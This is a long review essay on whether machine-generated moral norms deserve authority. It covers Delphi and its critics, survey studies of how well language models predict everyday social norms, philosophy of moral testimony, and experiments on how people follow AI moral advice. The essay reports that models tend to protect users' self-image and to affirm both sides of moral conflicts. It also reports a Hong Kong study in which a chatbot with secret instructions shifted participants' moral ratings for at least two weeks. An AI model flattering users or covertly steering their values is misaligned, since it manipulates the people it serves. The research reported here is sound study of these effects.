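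Current models seem to have the information needed to distinguish these standards. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and looked for the attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) that change the model's verdict. The heads that affected moral verdicts had about as much effect on verdicts about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't.

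Yet when Liga and colleagues gave the models a few examples and had them complete "is a matter of", the models ranked first the standard that human annotators had chosen in 81 to 92% of cases. So although the same model produces "you shouldn't" for a theft and for a risky shortcut, a designer could have it state which standard it is applying. Delphi was not one of the 14 models, and its users got no such label.

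### The average of many opinions

In a well-known contest, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average of their guesses came very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues use this example to argue against learning morality from a crowd. Anyone can check an ox's weight on a scale, but moral questions have no single answer that can be checked that way, so a system that treats the average opinion as the answer makes the majority right by definition. They point to prejudice against Roma people, which is common in much of Europe and the majority view in some areas. A model that learned from people's judgements there could learn the prejudice and return it as a verdict. They also quote John Stuart Mill on beliefs that a whole age shares and a later age finds absurd, and give the defence of slavery as an example.

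Jiang and colleagues reply that, if objective moral truths exist, averaging many judgements may approach them, just as averaging many guesses gets closer to the number of marbles in a jar. But this works only if people's errors are mostly their own. Suppose that each person's judgement is

*xᵢ* = *t* + *b* + *eᵢ*

where *t* is the truth, *b* is an error that everyone shares, and *eᵢ* is the error peculiar to that person. As the crowd grows, the individual errors cancel out and the average settles at *t* + *b*. Prejudice against Roma people belongs in *b*. Asking more people from the same population would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

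Jiang and colleagues accept the substance of this, as their repairs to Delphi show. Both sides agree that the majority can be wrong, but they dispute whether Delphi's output implies that it is right. The researchers don't say it is. But if someone asked about refusing to rent a flat to a Roma family and got "it's okay", the answer would look like approval, and the screen wouldn't show the researchers' opinion of it.

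The crowd in Delphi's case wasn't a cross-section of any country either. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's moral outlook, reworded as statements that it could accept or reject:

- On a scale that compares three kinds of moral concern, Delphi put personal rights and freedoms first, then religion and purity, then community.
- On a scale with five kinds, it ranked care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty.
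- On a scale of utilitarian attitudes, it agreed every time that the welfare of all people matters equally, and never that harming someone is acceptable for the greater good.

Earlier research links this pattern to young, liberal, highly educated Westerners. Most of the people who labelled Delphi's training data seem to fit that description, as far as the datasets' makers recorded these traits.

The match is suggestive but fairly loose. Fraser and colleagues had no questionnaire answers from the annotators, so they compared Delphi with published averages for demographic groups. Some results didn't fit. Delphi labelled it acceptable to divert a runaway streetcar so that it kills one worker instead of five, although it had rejected every statement in favour of harming some people to help others. It also labelled as wrong all five examples of disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating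 its dog after a car had killed it. People who base their morality on rights and harm usually tolerate such acts.

Delphi's answers about abortion show how much can depend on the crowd and the version of the model. According to media reports, an early version of the website answered "it's murder" to "aborting a baby". Version 1.0.4 answered "it's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal. The poll was about law, not morality, but it gives an idea of the split, which neither of Delphi's answers reflects.

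*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on language models, still reports this criticism. It says the narrow group of annotators is a particular problem because the researchers presented Delphi as a future source of moral judgement, not only as a representation of its data.

### Disagreement in the data

Jiang and colleagues regard the diversity of judgements in their data as a strength. Talat and colleagues think it can be a strength only in a description, such as a survey, which ought to record that people disagree. In their view, a guide based on diverse judgements would contradict itself, and a guide that both approves and condemns the same act is no use to anyone.

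Jiang and colleagues call this "philosophically mistaken". They say a finished moral theory has to be consistent, but the judgements that go into it do not. Philosophers usually start from conflicting intuitions and reconcile them by revising both the intuitions and the principles, as Rawls advised. This is a good defence of moral theory but a poor one of Delphi, which, as Jiang and colleagues concede, doesn't resolve inconsistencies in the way such theories require, so its users received verdicts that no one had yet reconciled.

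Fraser and colleagues easily found contradictions in Delphi's judgements. It rejected both the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions and the statement that such an action may be wrong. Over ten wordings of each claim, its agreement score was 10 out of 10 for the claim that an action in accordance with scripture can't be wrong, but only 3.5 for the same claim about religious tradition.

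People contradict themselves too. In response, Fraser and colleagues quote Jaques, who criticised an earlier project on the ethics of self-driving cars: "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." A model's inconsistencies affect more people than a friend's inconsistent advice does, because they affect everyone who uses the wrong wording.

### Missing circumstances

Delphi judges a situation only from the text someone types. "Stealing money if you are bored" doesn't specify who is stealing, from whom, or how much. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose different solutions to moral dilemmas when they acted them out in virtual reality than when they read about them. They add that it may be impossible to determine in advance which circumstances matter to a decision.

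In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 prompts from each of three parts of ETHICS, a widely used test of models' moral judgement. They found that 17% of the prompts on utilitarianism and 8% of those on deontology (roughly, the ethics of duties and rules) needed more context before anyone could answer them correctly. Delphi's training data included a different part of ETHICS, made up of short everyday scenarios, so these figures don't measure the data that Delphi learned from. They do suggest that missing context is a common but not universal problem.

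This objection has weakened somewhat since 2022, because a person can now describe a situation to a chatbot at length and answer its questions. It still applies to stored norm statements, such as the rules of thumb in Social-Chem-101, because conversation with the reader cannot recover the original circumstances.

### Who answers for a verdict

Talat and colleagues argue that when Delphi gives bad moral advice, readers don't know whom to blame, as they would with a newspaper columnist. We hold agents accountable for what they do, and a machine isn't an agent. The crowd workers could answer for the judgements they wrote, but Delphi uses those judgements to produce new ones that no worker made or knows about. These seem to express what people in general think, but they aren't the views of any particular person, organisation or company.

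Responsibility was somewhat clearer in practice. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, ran the website under its own name. Fraser and colleagues report that social media users began posting Delphi's mistakes almost immediately. Delphi's researchers then rewrote the site's explanation of its purpose and updated the software to prevent racist and sexist answers. This provided some accountability, but it depended on bad publicity and the researchers' goodwill, and no individual user could have insisted on it.

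The problem would be worse if a moral model were one component of a larger system. European data protection law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions that affect them. But people won't challenge a moral judgement if they don't know a machine has made one, and Talat and colleagues point out that users would have little chance to challenge a moral prediction hidden under several layers of software.

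*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) discusses a related criticism by Stader, that a judgement connects something general to a particular case and can therefore be justified with reasons, whereas Delphi has only data and statistical calculation. That was a fair description of Delphi, which answered in a few words, but it is less true of current models, at least in their output. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used 100 moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Models then wrote their own lists, and a separate model checked the overlap. The lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points, and models in the study also raised many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

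A small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, scored 86.2% on the same test, higher than one of the leading models. When the models simply had to analyse the dilemmas, it scored 53.5%, compared with about 70% for the leading three. Listing considerations therefore seems to be the easier task. Zhu and Lazar say that listing them shows a model's knowledge, and that organising them into a sound answer is a different ability.

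Even a perfect list of reasons would do little for accountability. A reader can inspect the reasons and may spot a bad one, which is a real improvement on "it's wrong". But listing the reasons doesn't oblige anyone to correct the verdict or compensate the person who acted on it.

### Closing off debate

Talat and colleagues attach most importance to debate. Slavery was abolished, and gay and transgender people gained acceptance, because some people disagreed with the majority. A model that learns from existing judgements relies on majority opinion but gives nobody a chance to take part, which they call "populism without democracy". They conclude that automating ethical decisions "forecloses possibilities for debate and contestation".

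This is exaggerated as a claim about Delphi's website, which provoked much public argument about both its answers and the idea of such a machine. But a user couldn't improve the next visitor's answer by winning an argument with Delphi. A user who objects to a chatbot's answer may well get a different one, but that doesn't ordinarily change what the model will tell someone else. A person who loses a moral argument, by contrast, may give different advice for years afterwards. The worry is more convincing when many people consult a model, its makers seldom retrain it, and nobody outside the company can get it changed.

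### "Unsafe at any accuracy"

Talat and colleagues take this phrase from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangers built into the design of American cars. They argue that better predictions don't fix a machine that issues moral judgements, just as driving slowly doesn't fix a badly designed car. Accuracy here means agreement with what people said, so a model with a perfect score would reproduce any prejudice they shared. It would still turn a divided population into a single verdict, with no one to hold responsible for it and no good way to contest it.

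Checking the outputs therefore can't be enough. A reviewer who removes wrong answers makes the model more accurate, but most of these faults would remain even if every answer were "right".

Later work lends the point some support. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They found that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios, and warn that this may not show whether models have the abilities that real use requires. Lazar also co-wrote the optimistic study of moral considerations, so the criticism doesn't come only from people who dismiss the models. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) cites Talat and colleagues among critics who regard sorting cases into fixed moral categories as a category error that flattens the plurality of values. It recommends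 examining a model's arguments instead of its isolated decisions.

Still, a reviewer can do more than approve or delete, contrary to the slogan. A reviewer who signs a norm statement can be asked to defend it. A reviewer can also change "it is rude" to "most of the American workers we asked thought it rude", which is a different claim. Neither kind of review would completely satisfy Talat and colleagues, but both address faults that accuracy doesn't measure.

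The slogan also doesn't specify an alternative. Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that are safe because people designed them well, like seat belts, rather than because the machines make moral judgements. This is sensible advice for a machine with a narrow job, but it is harder to apply to general chatbots, which people already ask for moral advice. A company could have its chatbot decline every such question, but many ordinary requests, such as how to tell a friend that you can't come to her wedding, have some moral content.

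### Attributed statements

"Most people surveyed in X disapprove of this" describes opinion and doesn't rank anything by how it ought to be, so the premise about moral judgements doesn't apply to it. Talat and colleagues themselves allow that a representative collection of judgements might be useful for measuring and describing the moral views of populations, provided that researchers justify the method by comparing it with surveys, ethnographies and experiments. So their argument applies to bare verdicts, and their general claim holds at most for models that return them.

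Accuracy is also the right test for an attributed statement. If 62% of the people surveyed disapproved, a model that reports 90% is wrong. This test requires an actual survey, but a language model can just as easily write "most people surveyed in X disapprove" when nobody has surveyed anyone. That sentence is worse than a bare verdict because it presents a guess as evidence. Few generated norms would pass the comparison with ordinary social science that Talat and colleagues ask for. For example, Pham and colleagues had ChatGPT write norms that name a culture but are not based on a survey.

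Researchers can separate a model's prescriptive claims from its descriptive ones by asking for each separately. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks three questions about the same dilemma: whether an action is morally acceptable, whether people would do it, and whether the model itself would. But the descriptive question is about what people do, and most norm statements are about what people approve of, which would need a fourth question.

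Even an accurate, attributed answer doesn't settle how to use it. Fraser and colleagues imagine a system that reports that 70% of annotators think an action right and 30% think it wrong, and ask whether anyone could learn from this how a machine should act. Their example is the Moral Machine, a project that asked people whom a self-driving car should hit if it couldn't avoid hitting someone. Most respondents preferred that it hit overweight people rather than athletes. A researcher can report that preference without recommending it, but an engineer who programs a car to follow it has made a moral decision, and the survey doesn't make the respondents responsible for that decision.

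## The case that an accurate system can deserve deference

Someone who has just moved to a new country may ask a neighbour whether to bring a gift to dinner, and will probably follow the advice without asking whose opinion it is or how many people share it. Treating the answer as authoritative is sensible, because the neighbour knows more about local customs than the newcomer does and a mistake would do little harm. If a language model describes those customs as accurately as the neighbour does, it is hard to see why the newcomer shouldn't treat its answer the same way.

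A model could plausibly have learned social norms, since its training text includes many accounts of what people did at dinners and what the other guests thought. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* describes a view among several researchers that models are therefore a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". Surveys can test how accurate the models are.

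### Models compared with individual people

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) ran such a test for the United States in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours, such as singing, flirting and working on a laptop, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. A group of 555 Americans, balanced by gender, age, politics and education, had each rated how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of these scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 9.

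The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating, repeated the question five times, and averaged the answers. They then calculated the same error for every model and every person:

error = (1/*n*) Σ |*rᵢ* − *mᵢ*|

Here *rᵢ* is the person's rating or the model's estimate for scenario *i*, *mᵢ* is the average human rating, and *n* is the number of scenarios.

| Model | Average error, in scale points | People it outperformed | People it outperformed when its estimates were rounded |
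|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because people could answer only in whole numbers. Even so, the models estimated an average, while the people gave their own ratings. A woman who knows that most Americans don't mind kissing at the cinema, but dislikes it herself, would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is largely a person's estimate of a shared standard. Olle Häggström, in the blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), even considers the comparison rigged in favour of humans, since human opinion defines the right answers, although only the models had been told to aim for the average.

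The same four researchers addressed this problem in a 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, in which 320 people also estimated the average ratings. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers even when asked what the population thought. So a newcomer to the United States who wants to know how people would rate some ordinary behaviour would probably do better to ask a good model than a randomly chosen American.

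### Ninety societies

A newcomer most needs to know how the new place differs from home, and models are much worse at this. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, covering 150 scenarios rated from −2.5 to +2.5. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating for each scenario.

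Within a single society, the models' estimates matched the ratings well, with average correlations between 0.83 and 0.87. When a single scenario was compared across societies, the average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33. Both results are possible because a model can do well within each country by knowing what people think nearly everywhere. The models also understated the differences between societies, with a spread less than half of what the survey found.

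The models did best on behaviour that people tend to call vulgar. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgarity. If so, models are least informative about ordinary habits that people rarely write about and that guidebooks are also likely to omit. Asking in the local language helped a little, but no model recovered the surveyed differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

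The comparison with individuals also differed. Averaged over the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to the local average than 82% of respondents were, and the other three models were closer than between 46% and 58%. In the society where each model did worst, it was closer than between 2% and 17% of respondents. As in the first American study, respondents gave only their own opinions, so in some places almost any local would be a better guide than the model.

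The survey's samples weren't nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students. This probably doesn't explain the poor results, because the students' averages were almost identical to the full sample's, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates. All four models have since been superseded, and newer ones may do better. For now, the case for deference is strong for everyday American norms but weak for many of the places where a foreigner would most want help.

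### Errors that other models repeat

People often check advice by asking someone else, but asking a second model is a weaker check because models tend to make the same mistakes. In the 2025 American study, the correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. People rated mumbling at the movies 4.00 out of 9 on average, while all four models rated it below 2. Strimling and colleagues think the models' ratings reflected the word's bad connotations and not the fact that mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. All four models also rated kissing there as more acceptable than people did.

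In the 2026 follow-up, averaging several models' estimates improved them very little. Averaging people's estimates helped a great deal, because individuals made larger but more varied mistakes than the models did. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked best.

Researchers have found the same pattern in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. As models become more accurate, a second model may therefore become less useful as a check on the first.

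A widely used model that is wrong about gift-giving customs can mislead everyone who asks, and another model may well confirm the mistake, whereas a neighbour who is wrong misleads one newcomer, whom the next neighbour will probably correct. It is therefore sensible to ask a local person as well, at least when a mistake would matter.

### Artificial moral advisers

Some philosophers would go further and let a machine advise people on what they ought to do. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" based on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts, has no personal stake, stays calm, and is consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, which gives the same verdict for everyone, their advisor would take the user's own principles and values into account. For example, someone who cares about animal welfare but has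 ten minutes to choose a caterer could get advice based on facts she has no time to check. They argue that this would increase her autonomy, because she would act more consistently on values she already holds.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers worried in 2020 that a user might simply accept such an adviser's conclusions. They proposed a Socratic assistant that would question the user's reasoning, point out gaps, supply facts and leave the conclusion to the user.

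Neither proposal gives much support to treating generated norms as authoritative. Delphi based its verdicts on crowd workers' judgements, regardless of the user's own values, and a stored rule of thumb can't ask the reader questions. A current chatbot is closer to what these philosophers had in mind, but they were defending a machine with particular abilities, which a given model must be shown to have.

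Existing tests don't show very well whether a model deserves deference. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, all but one tested models' verdicts, and 52 scored models against a reference answer. Only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. Thirty-three asked for justifications, but none checked whether the stated reasons had led to the verdict. Nearly all the papers also used short scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts, which Snoswell and colleagues liken to doing 99% of the work for the model.

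In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) had members of the public compare answers from six models with answers from non-philosophers, without seeing which was which. On 12 scenarios from earlier research, no model did significantly worse than the non-philosophers on any of five questions, such as which answer best identified the morally relevant features. On 12 new scenarios that buried those features among irrelevant details, three of the six models did significantly worse than the non-philosophers at identifying them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest estimate, which implies that its answer would win about 41% of direct comparisons with the human one.

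Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well detect more. The comparison also favored the humans, because the researchers used the best of several human answers to each scenario. Still, the experiment shows that a model can score well on tidy cases but not when it has to work out what matters, as it would with a real user's long, one-sided story.

Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, used real problems: 3,023 dilemmas that listeners had sent to a Danish radio programme. In one, a woman learns that her partner has been seeing his former girlfriend and mentions it only when asked. Three guests discuss each dilemma on air. The researchers had models answer the same dilemmas freely, and used language models to extract and match the suggestions. The model that did the matching, Gemma 3, was also one of the models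 under test, which could have biased the scores slightly in its favour. The researchers then calculated

score = ½ [*A* / *N* + *A* / (*A* + *C*)]

where *A* counts matched suggestions that both sides recommend or both advise against, *C* counts matched suggestions on which they take opposite positions, and *N* is the total number of suggestions from both sides.

Scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.57. For comparison, two identical lists with one match per suggestion would score only 0.75. A small model from the French company Mistral came first, ahead of GPT-5, and a Danish company's model came last, so neither size nor local origin guaranteed better agreement. The guests are celebrities, politicians and other public figures on an entertainment programme, so agreement with them is some evidence that advice would sound acceptable in Denmark, but much weaker evidence that the advice is good.

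### Predicting opinion and having authority

Kilov and colleagues compare moral judgement with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so nobody would call it a good mathematician. Similarly, a model's ability to predict moral opinion perfectly gives it no authority over what anyone should do.

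Law provides a partial exception, because some legal standards depend on what ordinary people consider reasonable. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, uses language models to estimate these judgements about negligence, consent and the meaning of contracts. In such cases, an accurate prediction of opinion is directly relevant to the right answer. But the law leaves the decision to a judge or jury, even when a model can accurately predict the verdict.

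A model's advice may not represent the opinion of any one community. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) argues that such advice draws on so many different sources that it lacks the prescriptive force any particular community would recognise. It also cites Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found that models often disagree with one another about everyday dilemmas. This disagreement makes shared errors less of a worry for moral advice than for predictions of average ratings, but it also leaves someone who wants to defer with the problem of choosing a model.

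Häggström makes the related point that people often break norms they know, and that a model may do the same. A model that accurately estimates ratings when asked for a number may therefore not use that knowledge when it gives advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* cites tests in which models tended to protect users' self-image and to affirm both sides of a moral conflict.

### Moral testimony

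Suppose a model's moral advice were reliable. Philosophers still disagree about whether people should rely on moral testimony, which means accepting moral conclusions from others. In a well-known example from Alison Hills (2009), Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. She asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her it is wrong, and she believes it without thinking further. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says she lacks understanding because she can't explain why it is wrong or work out whether the same reasons apply to eggs or leather.

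The objection applies fully to a norm stated without reasons. It applies less to a chatbot that explains its answer and responds to questions, if the user considers the explanation. A reason can be good even if it didn't produce the model's verdict, so Eleanor could learn from it.

Other philosophers defend deference. Paulina Sliwa pointed out in 2012 that people rightly ask for moral advice when they are angry or have a personal interest in the answer. David Enoch argued in 2014 that if another person's judgement is more reliable than mine, deferring to it can lower the risk that I will wrong someone. Insisting on my own judgement would then make other people bear the extra risk for the sake of my independence.

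This argument is strong when I know whose judgement is more reliable. A newcomer can find out whether her neighbour was right about gifts by watching what the other guests do, but she has no comparable way to check a model's record on moral questions. The public may not be good at recognising expertise either. Kilov and colleagues included answers from professional moral philosophers in the experiment with the new scenarios, and the raters did not prefer those answers to other people's.

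### When a custom is expected but wrong

For many customs, knowing what people expect is nearly enough to decide what to do. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea) gives the example of a guest in Japan who would prefer to keep her shoes on, but whose host expects her to take them off. That expectation is itself a good reason to take them off, because it is the host's home and doing so is only a small inconvenience. If she trusts an accurate model about the custom, she will usually act well.

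Suppose a manager moves to a branch office where colleagues take clients to dinner and, by custom, invite only the men on the staff. She asks a model, "Would people here think it inappropriate to invite the women?" The model correctly answers yes, and she has good reason to believe it and plan for the reaction. But that answer doesn't settle whether she should invite them. The custom denies the women contacts that may affect their careers, and people's expectations don't make that fair.

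The prediction is still useful because she learns from it that a client may object, and that the women may suffer for it if she invites them without asking first. She could talk to them privately, tell the client in advance who is coming, or move the meeting to a lunch that everyone attends. She would be less able to change the custom if the model did not describe it.

A perfectly accurate average could also mislead her about who holds the expectation. Suppose 60 men each rate inviting the women at −2 and 40 women each rate it at +1.5, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The average is −0.6. A model that estimated −0.6 would have no error, but "people here consider it slightly inappropriate" would describe neither group and would hide the approval of the women, whom the custom excludes.

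The kind of adviser Giubilini and Savulescu propose would start from the manager's own values. If she believes in equal treatment, it could help her find a way to invite the women without exposing them to retaliation. If her successor sees nothing wrong with the custom, it might help him follow it more consistently.

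## Do readers take generated norms as authoritative?

The manager at the branch office asked what people there would think, so she knew the answer would describe their opinions. Most readers of a generated norm haven't asked such a specific question. They come across "it is rude to run a blender at 5am" in a guide or a chatbot's answer and have to work out whether it is a report of what people think or an instruction.

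The grammar of a generated norm gives readers little information about who holds it, or where and when it applies. "It is rude" doesn't identify who disapproves, as "I find it rude" would. "To run a blender" has no subject, so the rule seems to cover everybody, even someone who lives in a detached house, and the present tense gives no date. In conversation, people usually know these things from the speaker. A child whose grandmother says it's rude knows who disapproves and roughly where the rule applies, but a reader of a generated sentence has no such speaker to go by.

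Calling something "rude" both reports disapproval and expresses it. "It's rude, but nobody minds" sounds contradictory, and so does "it's rude, but there's no reason not to do it". So a reader can't accept the bare verdict and keep her own opinion, as she could with a survey result.

### One norm written four ways

The survey in the last row is imaginary.

| Wording | What it commits the writer to | What would show that it is wrong |
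|---|---|---|
| It is rude to run a blender at 5am. | The conduct deserves disapproval, whoever does it and wherever they live | An argument about manners, or a case where it does no harm; a survey alone could not |
| People think it is rude to run a blender at 5am. | Disapproval is common among some unnamed people | Hard to say, because nobody knows whom to ask |
| Most people in American apartment buildings think it is rude to run a blender at 5am if the neighbours can hear it. | A majority of a named group disapproves, under a stated condition | A good survey of that group |
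| In a March 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in American apartment buildings, 71% called it rude to run a blender at 5am if the neighbours could hear it. | Someone carried out this survey and got this result | The survey's own records |

The last version is the most detailed, but it requires readers to accept the least. It will remain true even if blenders become silent. The third version could become false as opinion changes, and the second is so vague that it hardly improves on the first.

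Delphi's makers put a notice under each answer that it had extrapolated its responses from a survey of US crowd workers. One early user knew this and still looked to the answers for guidance. In Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022), the cognitive scientist Jim Davies describes typing in "getting a fecal transplant", an effective medical treatment, and getting the answer "It's disgusting". He thought this was a realistic account of what people might say. But he also wanted to know what to do about it ("Is it okay to do disgusting things, or not?"), so he typed "Do something disgusting", and Delphi answered "It's wrong". Davies was testing Delphi for an article, though, and finding out how ordinary readers behave takes experiments.

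### How people rate machine advice

Nearly all the relevant experiments concern moral advice or judgements of particular cases, not general norm statements. They can show whether people respect machine-generated answers about right and wrong, but applying their results to a sentence like the one about the blender is an inference.

People tend to rate a machine's advice highly when they don't know who wrote it. In the best-known comparison, published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 people rate the advice that GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist, gave on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and saw no significant difference in nuance. In a first study,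 GPT's explanations were also rated slightly higher than those of ordinary people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution because the column's questions are so difficult.

Part of the effect may come from writing style. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above human ones when they did not know the source. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that the human answers came from undergraduates and attributes GPT-4's advantage to its writing style.

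Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. Their raters were members of the public, business students, and a small panel of ethics scholars and clergy. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, the average ratings of GPT-4's and Appiah's advice differed by 0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When raters had to choose between the two, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The scholars and clergy picked it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few to say whether this was more than chance.

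People can find advice useful without treating it as authoritative, and many dislike the idea of asking a machine at all. In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and chose a human expert over ChatGPT as the source of advice 72.6% of the time. The second read both pieces of advice with the sources marked and preferred the human's 53.2% of the time. The third read them with the sources hidden and preferred the human's 46.3% of the time. The drop from 72.6% probably overstates how far reading the advice wins people over, because the first group said whom they would want advice from, while the others said which advice was more useful.

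Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar reluctance in experiments with 230 people, using answers from two GPT-3.5 models. In dilemmas that required harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, participants agreed more with the machine's answers than with other people's. Yet they agreed about half a standard deviation less with answers they *believed* a machine had written. The belief may not have caused the disagreement, since people may attribute answers they dislike to a machine. With the more advanced model, this bias was not statistically significant in footbridge-type dilemmas.

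### Advice changes judgements even when people distrust it

If people who distrusted machine advice also ignored it, there would be little to worry about. The experiments on influence suggest that they don't.

In an early study, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save others. They then showed its advice to participants who had to judge such a dilemma (767 people, according to bidt's *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*). The advice influenced participants even if they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much. In a follow-up with 1,269 people, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a recommendation without an argument had as much influence as one with an argument. This matters for norm statements, which usually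 come without reasons.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary problems. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find you could get $300 online. Participants in Britain marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

In their first study, 189 people read advice that supported either a selfish or a generous option. GPT-4o had written all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than the AI (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), but attributing the advice to him made no significant difference to how far they followed it.

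The second study tested whether giving bad advice first would reduce a chatbot's influence. The 490 participants began by asking a chatbot their own questions, and the researchers had set it up to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep three varieties of potted plant. People rated it much lower, but when it then gave sensible-looking advice about a dilemma, they followed that advice about as much as people who had used the helpful version.

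In the third study, 663 people read selfish advice with good reasons, with absurd ones, such as that aliens might abduct and reward a shrewd seller, or with only a restatement of the problem. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than the restatement did. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from the advice, towards the generous option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it without weighing the reasons.

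Participants deferred to the machine only in part. On a scale from −50, the selfish option the machine recommended, to +50, the fully generous option, the average answer in the groups that got good reasons or no reasons fell from 25.3 to 16.9. That is 8.4 of the 75.3 points they could have moved toward the recommendation, or 11%. As a group, they gave the advice some weight but mostly kept their own opinions, though the average could hide a few people who switched completely among many who ignored the machine.

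Other studies broadly agree that the source makes little difference. In two studies with 1,925 people in total, Ikeda (2024, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*) found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. But the advice had little influence on decisions based on negative emotions, and none when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, the median judgement moved from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale after an adviser recommended minimising deaths, with no detectable difference between a robot adviser and a human one.

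The effects may last when a chatbot is trying to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot with secret instructions then argued for a stricter view of acts they had rated below 5 and a more lenient view of acts they had rated above 5. The low ratings rose on average from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. The high ratings fell by less, from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed, and participants found the two chatbots equally convincing.

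The study is small, and its result is harder to interpret because the chatbot always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation. Reading a norm statement in a database also involves no argument, so the finding applies more to chatbots that a company has designed to promote particular norms.

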